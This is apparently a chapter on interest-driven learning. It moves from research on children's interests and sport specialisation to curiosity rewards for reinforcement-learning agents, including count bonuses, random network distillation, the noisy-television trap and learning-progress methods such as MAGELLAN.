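Some interests are intense long before anyone is thinking about a career. *Planes, trains, automobiles--and tea sets* (2007), which drew on surveys and interviews of 177 parents, found that nearly a third of young children had an extremely intense interest in some category of objects or activities, and that such interests were far more common among boys.

Alexander, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *The development of conceptual interests in young children*, followed 215 children from the age of four, asking their parents every two months for two years what the children liked to do. They paid special attention to what they call conceptual interests, which lead a child to collect facts about a subject such as dinosaurs or horses. Staging battles with plastic dinosaurs didn't count as a conceptual interest on its own, but also wanting books about the different kinds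 did.

About half the children had a conceptual interest at some point, and a fifth kept one for at least a year. Conceptual interests were the only kind to decline significantly as the children started school. Alexander and colleagues suggest that school offers many new attractions and leaves less free time, while teachers have little opportunity to build on one child's interest in beetles.

These interests can give a child rich, well-organised knowledge, though usually of a narrow subject. It is less clear whether they help with school science later. *Science interests in preschool boys and girls* tracked the interests of 116 children from age 4 to 8. Among girls, early science interest predicted both achievement and how good they thought they were at science at age 8, but among boys it predicted neither.

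### Whether interest causes achievement

The difference between girls and boys might come from what their parents did. Alexander, Johnson and Kelley (2012), in *Longitudinal Analysis of the Relations Between Opportunities to Learn About Science*, studied the same group of children as the 2008 paper until they were seven, when 192 remained. Each year they measured how often a child showed an interest in science, and how many opportunities the family provided, such as museum visits, books and television programmes. Leaving out their allowance for other family activities, the model has two equations:

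interest next year = a × interest now + b × opportunities now + error

opportunities next year = c × opportunities now + d × interest now + error

The terms a and c account for the tendency of children to stay interested and of families to keep providing opportunities. If parents create interest by providing opportunities, b should be positive, and if they respond to existing interest, d should be positive. Only d was positive. Throughout the study, girls who showed an interest in science got more opportunities the following year. Boys did too at first, but later they got science books and programmes regardless of their interest. Early interest could therefore have made more difference to what girls learned than to what boys learned, because more of the girls' opportunities depended on it.

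Museum visits may still have sparked some of these interests, since parents said that many had begun at two or three, before the study started. Parents also supplied all the information, and those whose daughters liked science tended to like it themselves. Alexander and colleagues accept that their design can't establish causes.

Gfrörer did find that teenagers' activities affected their interests. He followed 2,655 German pupils from about 15 to 18 and looked at how often they read science books, watched science programmes or looked up science online in their own time. After he allowed for many differences between them, including their earlier interests and abilities, pupils who did these things more often developed stronger Investigative interests. There was no such effect on the other five types, which helps rule out the explanation that some pupils are just enthusiastic about everything.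 The results may differ from those for younger children because the teenagers had picked these activities themselves, whereas parents had arranged many of the younger children's.

A more direct test is to raise students' interest and see whether their grades improve. In a utility-value intervention, students write briefly about how their coursework relates to their lives or plans. *Addressing Stereotype Threat is Critical to Diversity and Inclusion in Organizational Psychology* describes one in which science students became more interested, especially those who were doing badly or expected to. Later versions raised end-of-semester grades among groups such as women in biology and students whose parents hadn't been to college. According to *Promoting positive beliefs toward research evidence*, these exercises are based on the idea that students will work harder at a subject if they see its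 use.

That also makes the results hard to interpret. A student may study more because she now thinks biology will get her into medical school, without finding it any more interesting. The exercises show that one short assignment can raise both interest and grades, but not how much of the improvement in grades came from interest.

Ability, opportunity and social expectation could each produce a link between interest and success even if interest itself had little effect. A pupil who is good at mathematics may enjoy it for that reason and would have done well anyway. Measuring ability separately helps distinguish its effect from that of interest. In *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, students' interests explained a further 15 per cent of the variation in their intention to become leaders after researchers accounted for general mental ability, though students who intend to lead may not lead well.

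Expectations are harder to remove because they begin so early. Gfrörer describes Linda Gottfredson's theory that children start to rule out jobs they think are wrong for their sex between about six and eight, and jobs of the wrong prestige from about nine. A girl may then report little interest in machines because she never seriously considered them. *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents’ vocational interests* cites a meta-analysis of about 500,000 people in which the average man had more Realistic interest than roughly 80 per cent of women, and the average woman had more Social interest than about 75 per cent of men. Some evidence suggests that hormones before birth also play a part, so expectations may not explain the whole gap. An inventory measures a girl's current interests, whatever their cause, so a counsellor can't learn from it what she would have liked if she had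 grown up elsewhere.

### Starting early or trying many things

If interest and practice strengthen each other, the obvious advice is to find a child's passion early and let her concentrate on it. *The NBA and Youth Basketball* traces the popularity of early specialisation in American sport to research on musicians and chess players. On that theory, the level a person reaches depends on how much deliberate practice (sustained work aimed at improving) she has done, and reaching the highest levels takes about ten years of it. Someone who starts at five and does nothing else should therefore have an advantage.

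Studies of athletes had produced conflicting results, partly because they mixed people of different ages and levels. The meta-analysis *Predictors of Junior Versus Senior Elite Performance are Opposite* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2022) separated junior success from adult success and found a pattern that largely explained the conflict. *Participation patterns in talent development in youth sports* gives the details. The best juniors tended to start their main sport early, practise it a great deal with a coach, and do little or no other sport. Adults who reached world class had tended to start later, practise other sports for more years and improve more slowly at first.

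They had still practised their main sport a lot. Everyone compared had trained hard, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that a dabbler will overtake them.

Studies that look only at athletes who are already very good also can't easily rule out a selection effect. Suppose reaching national level takes some combination of talent and early practice. Athletes who get there with little early practice must then have more talent, on average, than those who needed a great deal. If talent also decides who wins world titles, the champions will have practised less as children than other national-level athletes, even if extra practice would have helped every one of them.

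*Early sport specialization and youth athlete health*, a recent review, treats the evidence as failing to show that early specialisation generally improves performance. This doesn't prove that sampling several sports is better, and some sports may reward technical skills that children have to learn young.

The sports research is also limited as evidence about interest-led learning because coaches and parents make many of these decisions, so a child who plays four sports may not have chosen any of them.

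### Measures for any self-directed learner

An assessor can adapt several of these measures to any learner, human or artificial, that leaves a record of its choices. Stability is the simplest to adapt. A profile correlation can measure it in a single learner by comparing the learner's scores for several subjects at two different times, whereas a retest correlation requires a group of learners.

Suppose a girl rates the six Holland types, in the order listed above, as 3, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 3. If every rating later falls by one point, the profile correlation is still 1 because her preferences among the types are the same. If her Investigative and Artistic ratings swap instead, the correlation is 0.75, which makes her profile look fairly stable even though she now prefers art to science. An assessor should therefore report the top interest and the average level alongside the correlation.

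For breadth, Alexander and colleagues counted the topics each child took up over two years (four on average) and recorded how long the longest interest lasted. A plain count can mislead, because it gives a subject that takes up 1 per cent of a learner's time the same weight as one that takes up 90. An alternative is the effective number of subjects:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of time spent on one subject. The invented learner who divided her time between astronomy and music had an effective number of 1.98 in the first round, when astronomy took 55 per cent of her time. By round seven, when astronomy took 97 per cent, the number had fallen to 1.06, although she was still studying both subjects.

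Measuring fit takes more care. The studies of workers and students compare interests with a job or a course, but an assessor of a self-directed learner will often want to compare interests with skills. She can correlate the time the learner spends on each subject with its test scores in those subjects. A high correlation could mean that interest has built skill, or that the learner avoids whatever it finds hard. Repeated measurements help to tell these explanations apart, as they did with the children and their museums. The assessor can check whether time spent this month predicts improvement next month, and whether skill this month predicts time spent next month. She also has to keep the same choices available throughout, because a learner that has run out of exercises in a subject will look as if it has lost interest.

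## Rewarding an agent for surprise and novelty

The simplest curiosity rewards measure how rarely an agent has visited a state, or how badly it predicted what it would find there. Both serve as proxies for learning, because an agent usually has something to learn from unfamiliar states and failed predictions. They fail when a state is unfamiliar or unpredictable but offers nothing to learn.

### Counting visits

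For a count bonus, the agent only has to keep a tally. It records N(s), the number of times it has visited each state s, and every visit adds this amount to its reward:

β / √N(s)

With a weight β of 1, the vacuum cleaner earns 1 for its first visit to the cellar, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. The bonus shrinks at a known rate, and the agent needs no model of the house. According to *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), such methods explore almost as well as possible when the number of states is finite.

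A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same picture twice, so its counts would all stay at 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the tally with a pseudo-count, which comes from a density model, a program that gives each picture a probability based on the pictures so far. Call this probability ρ before the model trains on a picture and ρ′ just afterwards. If the model were keeping a real tally, in which N of the n pictures so far matched this one, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives:

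N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, N is 4.4. The agent gets the same bonus as for a place it has visited 4.4 times, even if it has never seen this exact picture.

Pseudo-counts require a density model whose probability for a picture never falls after it trains on that picture, because otherwise the count turns negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model has to learn more and more slowly over time. Pseudo-counts are also hard to run on many copies of a game at once, which is how developers usually collect enough experience.

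### Predicting what happens next

For a second kind of reward, the agent trains a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward is the size of the model's prediction error, so it also fades with familiarity, as the model improves.

If the model has to predict raw pixels, most of the error may come from details that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so it stays curious about them for ever. They wanted the agent to attend to things it can control and things that can affect it, and to ignore the rest. Their method has four steps:

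1. A network φ, the encoder, turns each picture into a short list of numbers called features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to make those guesses accurate, so it has no reason to keep information about the leaves.
4. A forward model f predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error becomes the reward.

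r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state, η is a scaling factor, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a maze of nine rooms from the video game Doom, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. From 270 steps away, the curious agent always learned to find it, while an agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, probably two runs out of three. An agent that predicted pixels instead of learned features found the vest from the shorter distance but not the longer one. It also struggled when the researchers covered 40 per cent of the picture with random noise, which made no difference to the agent with learned features.

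The method has its own drawbacks. The features change during training, so the reward for the same event changes too. The encoder may also drop something important. For example, a car that the agent can't steer could still run it over, but the encoder may leave the car out because its position may not help the inverse model predict the agent's last action.

### Imitating a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict the future at all. They gave a network random weights and never trained it. This target network g turns each picture into a list of meaningless numbers. A second network, the predictor h, learns to produce the same numbers from the same picture, and its error is the reward:

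r_intrinsic = ‖h(s′) − g(s′)‖²

The predictor trains only on pictures the agent has seen, so it matches the target well on familiar pictures and badly on new ones. Its error therefore works roughly like a count of how often the agent has seen similar pictures, without needing a tally or a density model. The error also takes little computation, since each batch of pictures needs only one pass through a network.

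A prediction error has four possible causes. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the right answer may be random, the model may be too limited to represent it, or training may have failed to find a good solution that exists. Only the first cause indicates novelty. The method's fixed network always gives the same answer for the same picture, which removes the second cause, and a predictor of the same design can in principle copy it exactly, which removes the third.

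However, the target can't adapt to its inputs, so if developers don't rescale the pictures first, its outputs may hardly differ from one picture to another. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks: sensitivity to the initial random weights, and a reward that fades away once the predictor has learned to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it.

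### Playing games out of curiosity alone

The effect of a curiosity reward is easiest to see when an agent has no other reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They recorded the game scores but did not use them to train the agents.

They also hid the end of each game from the agent. An agent that receives a positive reward at every step and nothing after it dies can score well in some games just by staying alive, so signaling that a game is over reveals part of the task. Without this signal, losing a life only sent the agent back to the start.

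The agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with learned features of Pathak's kind, and in 70 per cent with features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the agent kept hitting bricks because every hit left a more complicated pattern. Losing would have restored the full wall, which it could already predict. A simulated four-legged robot began to walk. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software malfunctioned. With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels.

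Random play is a weak baseline, yet some curious agents failed to beat it in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well in other games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so players who see more of the game often score more points. Warehouses and office networks aren't designed this way, so developers shouldn't expect curiosity to work as well there.

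### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms, collects keys and avoids skulls and lasers. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and for years the game was the standard test of exploration. The best earlier method that worked without demonstrations or access to the game's memory used pseudo-counts and averaged about 3,700 points.

In the 2018 random network distillation experiments, the agent with the new bonus scored an average of 8,152. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. An average human scores 4,753. The agent with the new bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and it consistently found more than half of them even without any task reward.

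The agent still rarely finished the level. The last room lies behind two locked doors, and the level has four keys for six doors, so the player has to walk past easy doors to save keys for the last two. The bonus was too small to make up for the points the agent gave up by waiting. The method also did not help in Pitfall!, where no agent found any positive reward.

Current implementations show how much such results depend on details. Yuan and colleagues compared the eight intrinsic rewards in the software library RLeXplore under the same conditions. After 25 million steps of Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation averaged 160 points, against 43 for no bonus, 31 for Pathak's method and less than 3 for the others they tested. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2018, because the agents then had about 20 times as much experience. In Hou, An and Du (2025), *Beyond Noisy-TVs*,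 random network distillation needed 40 to 50 million steps to make real progress, while a method that rewards improvement instead of error reached similar scores within 20 million. The RLeXplore comparison may therefore have stopped too early for random network distillation to make real progress.

The bonuses had mixed effects on other games. In Seaquest, the agent scored 942 without a bonus and 5,989 with random network distillation. In Gravitar, all the bonuses lowered the score, from 1,060 to between 130 and 836. Each figure comes from only three runs.

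Small engineering choices mattered as much as the choice of signal. In Super Mario Bros., random network distillation scored nothing unless the developers rescaled each picture by the running mean and spread of earlier ones. Almost all the rewards failed unless they were rescaled too. In one locked-door puzzle, earlier work reported a return of 0 for both Pathak's method and random network distillation, but Yuan and colleagues got 0.6 from each. Their agent without a bonus got 0.37, so some of the gain came from a better learning algorithm. A poor result from a curious agent is weak evidence against its signal until someone has checked these settings.

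### The noisy television

Suppose an agent finds a screen that shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If it predicts p, its average squared error is:

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The best prediction for a fair coin flip is 0.5, which still leaves a squared error of 0.25. More practice can't reduce this error, because the agent has already learned everything there is to know about the coin.

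Next to the screen is a maze with 20 corridors. The agent's error in each corridor is 1 on the first visit and halves each time, so it earns 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. If travel carries no penalty, the maze is more rewarding at first. After three visits to every corridor, the next visit to any of them is worth only 0.125, half as much as a step at the screen. The agent then goes to the screen and never leaves. It earns 40 from the coin every 160 steps, which is the most it could ever have earned from the whole maze.

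Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment about a screen full of static. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent a button that changed the channel at random. With the television present, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some eventually did.

Things other than a television can trap an agent in the same way. In the 2018 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action, so an agent close to a doorway couldn't know whether its next step would take it through. The agent rewarded for prediction errors kept going back and forth between two rooms, which explains its score of 400. A predictable process can also trap an agent if the agent's model is too small to learn the pattern or if the agent can't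 see the cause.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured the effect on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the learnable half of the grid, each cell's pattern stays the same. In the other half, every pixel is black or white with equal probability on each visit. The best guess for a random pixel has a squared error of 0.25, so the lowest expected error for a whole random pattern is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The table shows averages from five runs of 35,000 steps. The second column covers the last 5,000 steps, except for the first agent, whose figure covers the period after step 15,000. The last column is the final error in the learnable half.

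| Reward | Time in the learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Random network, given the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| No reward, random moves | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Random network, given the location | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 70.9% | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for plain prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Random movement did well partly because the grid has no walls and the agent starts right beside the learnable half. The result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang say the agent rewarded by visit counts wasted too much time on noise, but it spent more time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent and still learned much less. The order of the visits may matter as well as the total time.

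### Which signals withstand noise

A count bonus shrinks at the coin as it does anywhere else, regardless of what the agent sees there, and falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits. This works only if the agent counts locations. If it counts pictures instead, and the screen shows static, every picture is new and no count rises above 1.

Random network distillation has the same weakness, even though its inventors designed it to avoid randomness. The predictor soon learns the target's output for the two pictures a coin can produce, but a screen of 200 random pixels can produce 2²⁰⁰ pictures, so the predictor keeps receiving new ones. The method's success therefore depends on the network's input, which is why an agent using the method spent 52.8 per cent of its time in the learnable half when the network received the location, and 1.3 per cent when it received the pixels.

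Pathak's learned features remove noise unrelated to the agent's actions, such as the static that covered 40 per cent of the picture. They fail to remove noise that the agent can cause, for example by changing the channel on a television. A new channel reveals which action the agent took, so the encoder keeps information about the screen to help the inverse model identify that action. Hou and colleagues tested this kind of noise in a simple driving task by adding an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The share of possible states that the agent visited fell from 91 to 13 per cent with learned features, and from 46 to 28 per cent with random network distillation.

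An ensemble method trains several forward models and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. In a new corridor, the predictions vary. At the coin, they all converge on 0.5, so the reward disappears even though the prediction error remains. In the same driving task, adding noise reduced coverage from 91 to 61 per cent, which was still the second-highest figure with noise. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train and run several models.

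Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, instead trained one network to predict both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of randomness. The agent's reward is the actual squared error minus the predicted noise. For the coin, the reward eventually becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In a set of connected rooms with a television that the agent could control, this agent kept exploring, while an agent rewarded for prediction error alone got stuck.

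The network's estimate of the noise has to be accurate. If it treats something difficult as random, the agent is no longer rewarded for studying it. The agent also wastes its early training watching the screen if the network learns the noise level slowly. In Hou and colleagues' driving task, the method's coverage fell from 33 to 13 per cent. Bhaskara and Wang's version, in the last row of the table, learned the noise level of the random cells to within 5 per cent by step 400, but they have tried it only on this small grid.

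### Lingering near danger

Burda and colleagues found that once their random network distillation agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and called it "dancing with skulls".

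The researchers suggest that such states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. A count bonus, which is larger for states the agent has visited less often, shows how this rarity could make them rewarding. If the agent has stood on a safe ledge 10,000 times, another visit earns a bonus of 0.01. If it has been in mid-air above the skull only 25 times, because most attempts ended in death, another visit earns 0.2. The researchers offer their explanation tentatively, and they observed the behaviour without counting how often it happened.

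The way they added up the rewards may have contributed. They let the return for the curiosity reward continue after the game ended, because a player who fails a risky jump to a secret room loses only the time it takes to play back to that point. This led the agent to explore more rooms, but it also meant that dying only delayed its future curiosity rewards. A robot that falls down the stairs, unlike a player whose game restarts, may not get a second attempt.

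Curiosity can also keep an agent away from danger. Pathak's Mario agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, probably because dying early would have kept it in parts of the game that it already knew. A curious agent avoids a hazard if the place where it restarts has become more familiar than the hazard, and seeks the hazard out if the reverse is true. In either case, curiosity gives it no reason to value its own safety or anyone else's.

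### Recognising each failure in the logs

An assessor needs a log that records the agent's location, task reward and intrinsic reward separately at every step. To check for fixation on noise, she can plot the average intrinsic reward at each place against the number of visits. The curve falls towards zero in a learnable place but levels off at 0.25 at the coin. If the agent also spends more and more of its time where the curve has levelled off above zero, it is probably stuck. She can also apply the previous section's effective number of subjects to places. An agent that divides its time equally between two of 24 rooms has an effective number of 2.

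She then has to find out if the place is random or just too hard for the agent's model to learn. One way is to train a larger model on the recorded experience and test it on recordings it hasn't seen. If its error falls well below the plateau, the place has a pattern that the agent's model missed. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that never fades can bias the final policy, so fixation matters even when the agent still performs its task.

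When an agent stops exploring too early, the problem is easier to miss because the intrinsic reward drops to almost nothing, just as it would if the agent had finished exploring. Pathak and colleagues saw this when they moved a Mario agent from the first level to the third. Without further training, it travelled an average distance of 319. After 1.5 million more training iterations on curiosity alone, its average fell to 98. The agent couldn't get past a certain point and everything before it was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

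The assessor should compare the places the agent reached this week with those it reached earlier, and list any exits it has never used. If the agent no longer gets as far as it once did and some exits remain unused, it hasn't finished exploring. In a simulator, she can also place the agent just beyond the area it has explored. If the bonus jumps, there is still novelty ahead and the agent lacks the skill to reach it. If the bonus stays low in a place the agent has never seen, the signal has faded, as can happen with random network distillation.

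To detect attraction to hazards, the log must also record how close the agent comes to them. Intrinsic reward isn't enough, because in Montezuma's Revenge it rose sharply when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it picked up a useful object. Counting deaths isn't enough either, since a skilful agent can jump over a skull repeatedly without touching it. The clearest sign is that near misses continue after the task reward has stopped rising. For example, an agent attracted to a laser gate will turn round and go through it again instead of carrying on to the key beyond it.

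## Rewarding an agent for learning progress

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can keep collecting rewards by watching coin tosses, long after it has learned all it can about them. One remedy is to reward the agent only when its errors fall. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, a year after he described agents rewarded for the errors themselves. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) gives the example of a world full of red boxes, which each hold a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which hold random noise. An agent rewarded only for improvement has to learn to open the next red box to keep getting rewards.

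Schmidhuber also describes improvement as compression. A model that predicts its past observations well can store them in fewer bits, because it only has to record the exceptions. If a better model cuts the record from 1,000 bits to 940, the agent earns 60. In general:

r_intrinsic = L(θ_old, D) − L(θ_new, D)

L is the error or the number of bits, and D is the data. Both versions of the model have to be evaluated on the same data, since otherwise a run of easy observations would look like learning. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) bases a proposal for future agents on a reward of this form and points out that it makes curiosity depend on what the learner can already do. He writes that a person living 1,000 years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology.

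### An example with three activities

Suppose an agent can practise three activities. It has mastered the first, the second is random, and it can learn the third. The table shows its error in each round of practice.

| Round | Mastered | Random | Learnable | Progress on the learnable activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
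| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An agent that seeks errors would get stuck on the random activity, as it did on the coin toss. An agent that seeks progress gets no reward from the first two activities, so it stays with the third until the error settles at 0.10. The third activity then gives no reward either, and the agent moves on to whatever else is available.

The agent may also leave an activity before mastering it. If a fourth activity offered steady progress of 0.08, the agent would switch to it after round four, when its error on the third activity would still be twice its error on the one it has mastered. It can't know how fast it will improve at an activity it has never tried, so it has to make some choices at random.

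The agent loses interest in an activity as it runs out of things to learn from it. This is almost the reverse of the self-boosting interest that Murayama describes, in which knowing more about a subject makes a person want to know more. A physicist who has spent 30 years on one problem may be improving more slowly than she would at the piano, but she keeps working on the problem. The two accounts differ less if a subject keeps producing new questions. An agent could spend its whole life on astronomy if each solved problem led to another that it could learn to solve, though it would still leave during the first long stretch without progress.

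### Choices in the formula

Testing every new version of a model on everything the agent has ever seen takes too much computation, so practical systems use a shortcut. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, keep a list of the agent's errors at each kind of activity and compare two averages:

progress = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here ē(t) is the average of the most recent errors at attempt t, and ē(t − τ) is the same average τ attempts earlier. Typically, the average covers about 25 errors and τ is 15.

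If the agent gets worse at an activity, its learning progress turns negative and it avoids the activity. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that it should practise more instead, since the task may have changed or the agent may have begun to forget it. They recommend rewarding the size of the change in performance, whether it is a gain or a loss, as one of Schmidhuber's 1991 systems did. People seem to react similarly. In an experiment the paper cites, exploratory responses rose from 5 to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back.

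Dropping the sign makes the reward more sensitive to luck. Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses and compares its success rate over seven tosses with its rate over the next eight. It learns nothing, but the two rates will usually differ. The signed differences average zero, but their sizes average about 0.2, which is more than the learnable activity in the table ever earned. The agent would need about 130 tosses in each window to get that average below 0.05. With longer windows, though, it has to practise for longer before it detects any progress, and it goes on earning a reward for a while after it has stopped improving.

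The builder also has to decide what counts as one activity. If the agent in the table compared its latest errors regardless of what it was doing, switching from the random activity to the mastered one would look like progress of 0.20. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded this way would keep jumping between activities. Their program starts with a single region that covers every situation and action. When a region has collected about 250 experiences, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each part then has its own predictor and list of errors.

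They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot, which shared a room with a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. At some pitches the toy moved at random. At others it jumped to the robot, which made its distance from the robot trivial to predict. At the rest it stood still, and its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, concentrated on making the toy jump, and then moved on to the pitches that kept it still. Over 100 runs, it learned this harder part about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random, although it was slower at first because it was spending its time on the easy part.

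### The Playground Experiment

For their main test, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg or crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of each action. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. It had no information about how its actions affected its sensors. For example, it could detect that it had hit a toy only if it was facing that toy, because the sensor was on its head.

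Its only reward was progress in predicting what its sensors would register next. In one run, which the researchers describe in detail, its behaviour went through these stages:

1. It acted at random and hardly ever bit or hit anything.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking at any particular toy.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which kept leaving and re-entering its view.
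6. It bit the toy it could bite, and often succeeded.
7. It bashed the toy it could bash, and often succeeded.

Nobody had programmed this order or given the robot a reward for biting, but the order follows the number of settings each action needs: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. The researchers had also decided much of what there was to learn, because they chose the movements and sensors and let the toys come to rest after every action so that the robot could learn the effects in a reasonable time.

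A run took nearly a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. Every simulated robot reached a period in which it often bit the right toy, and 78 per cent reached one in which they often bashed the right toy. Only 34 per cent went through the full expected sequence, in which looking came first and badly aimed attempts came before well-aimed ones for both actions. Some robots concentrated on bashing before biting. In one run, well-aimed bashing appeared before any other focused activity. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this to infants, most of whom learn to sit before they crawl, though some crawl first.

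In 2016 Oudeyer and the developmental psychologist Linda Smith extended this comparison into an argument about how children develop. If a child practises whatever she is improving at, her body and surroundings help determine what she practises, and each new skill changes what she can learn next. Two equally curious infants could then develop differently because one has slightly stronger arms or a more slippery floor. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that progress-seeking models reproduce key features of infant development.

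The simulated robots in all 200 runs had the same body and the same toys, so the runs show that chance alone can send robots down different paths, but not how much a different body would matter. The paths also partly converged, since every robot ended up biting the right toy. An agent that loses interest in what it has mastered will eventually try what it skipped, if it has enough time and the activity is still available. A single run is therefore poor evidence of what the same design will do next time, especially if training is short.

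### Agents that set their own goals

The robot dog earned its reward for predicting the results of its actions, but an agent can predict that a locked door will stay shut without being able to open it. Other agents measure progress in competence instead. They set themselves a goal, try to reach it, record whether they succeeded, and prefer goals at which their success rate is changing. Researchers such as Cédric Colas, who surveyed these agents with colleagues in 2022, call them autotelic, meaning that they generate and pursue their own goals. Gaven and colleagues credit the approach with teaching physical robots complex skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours, citing a 2022 paper by Sébastien Forestier and colleagues.

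Progress is hard to track when there are thousands of goals. The agent could stop at intervals and test itself on all of them, but that takes far too long. It could update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but it would miss the effect of practising one goal on another. Experts could sort the goals into groups in advance and let the agent track each group, but they would have to know which goals belong together.

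MAGELLAN is a method for agents built on a language model, and it learns these connections itself. The language model reads a description of a goal g and turns it into a list of numbers, from which a small added network estimates C(g), the agent's chance of success. Training on recent successes and failures keeps the estimate up to date. The program also stores earlier versions of the estimator, so it can calculate:

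progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

For example, if the estimate for growing carrots rises from 0.3 to 0.5, progress is 0.2. Because the model represents similar goals by similar numbers, the estimate for growing peas will probably rise too, even if the agent has never tried to grow any. The agent then picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their estimated progress. The share picked at random falls from 100% at the start to 20% at the end.

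Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Growing a lion takes several steps and is impossible without water in the scene, because the plants at the start of the food chain need it. Of the 25,000 goals in the main test, 80 per cent were impossible, 16 per cent only required picking something up, and 0.1 per cent (about 25 goals) involved growing a carnivore. The agent used a small language model with 248 million weights and trained for 500,000 episodes.

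With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category of possible goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked each goal separately did not. An agent that tracked groups of goals chosen by experts learned faster than the one using MAGELLAN, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could easily ignore. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking. MAGELLAN's estimates were least accurate for carnivores, where the error was 0.30.

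The researchers also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent had been making rapid progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN carried this over to the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the expert groups. When the agent had been making no progress anywhere, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the expert groups helped the agent find something learnable sooner. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world learning because they used a small model in a tightly controlled world.

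### Whether people follow their own progress

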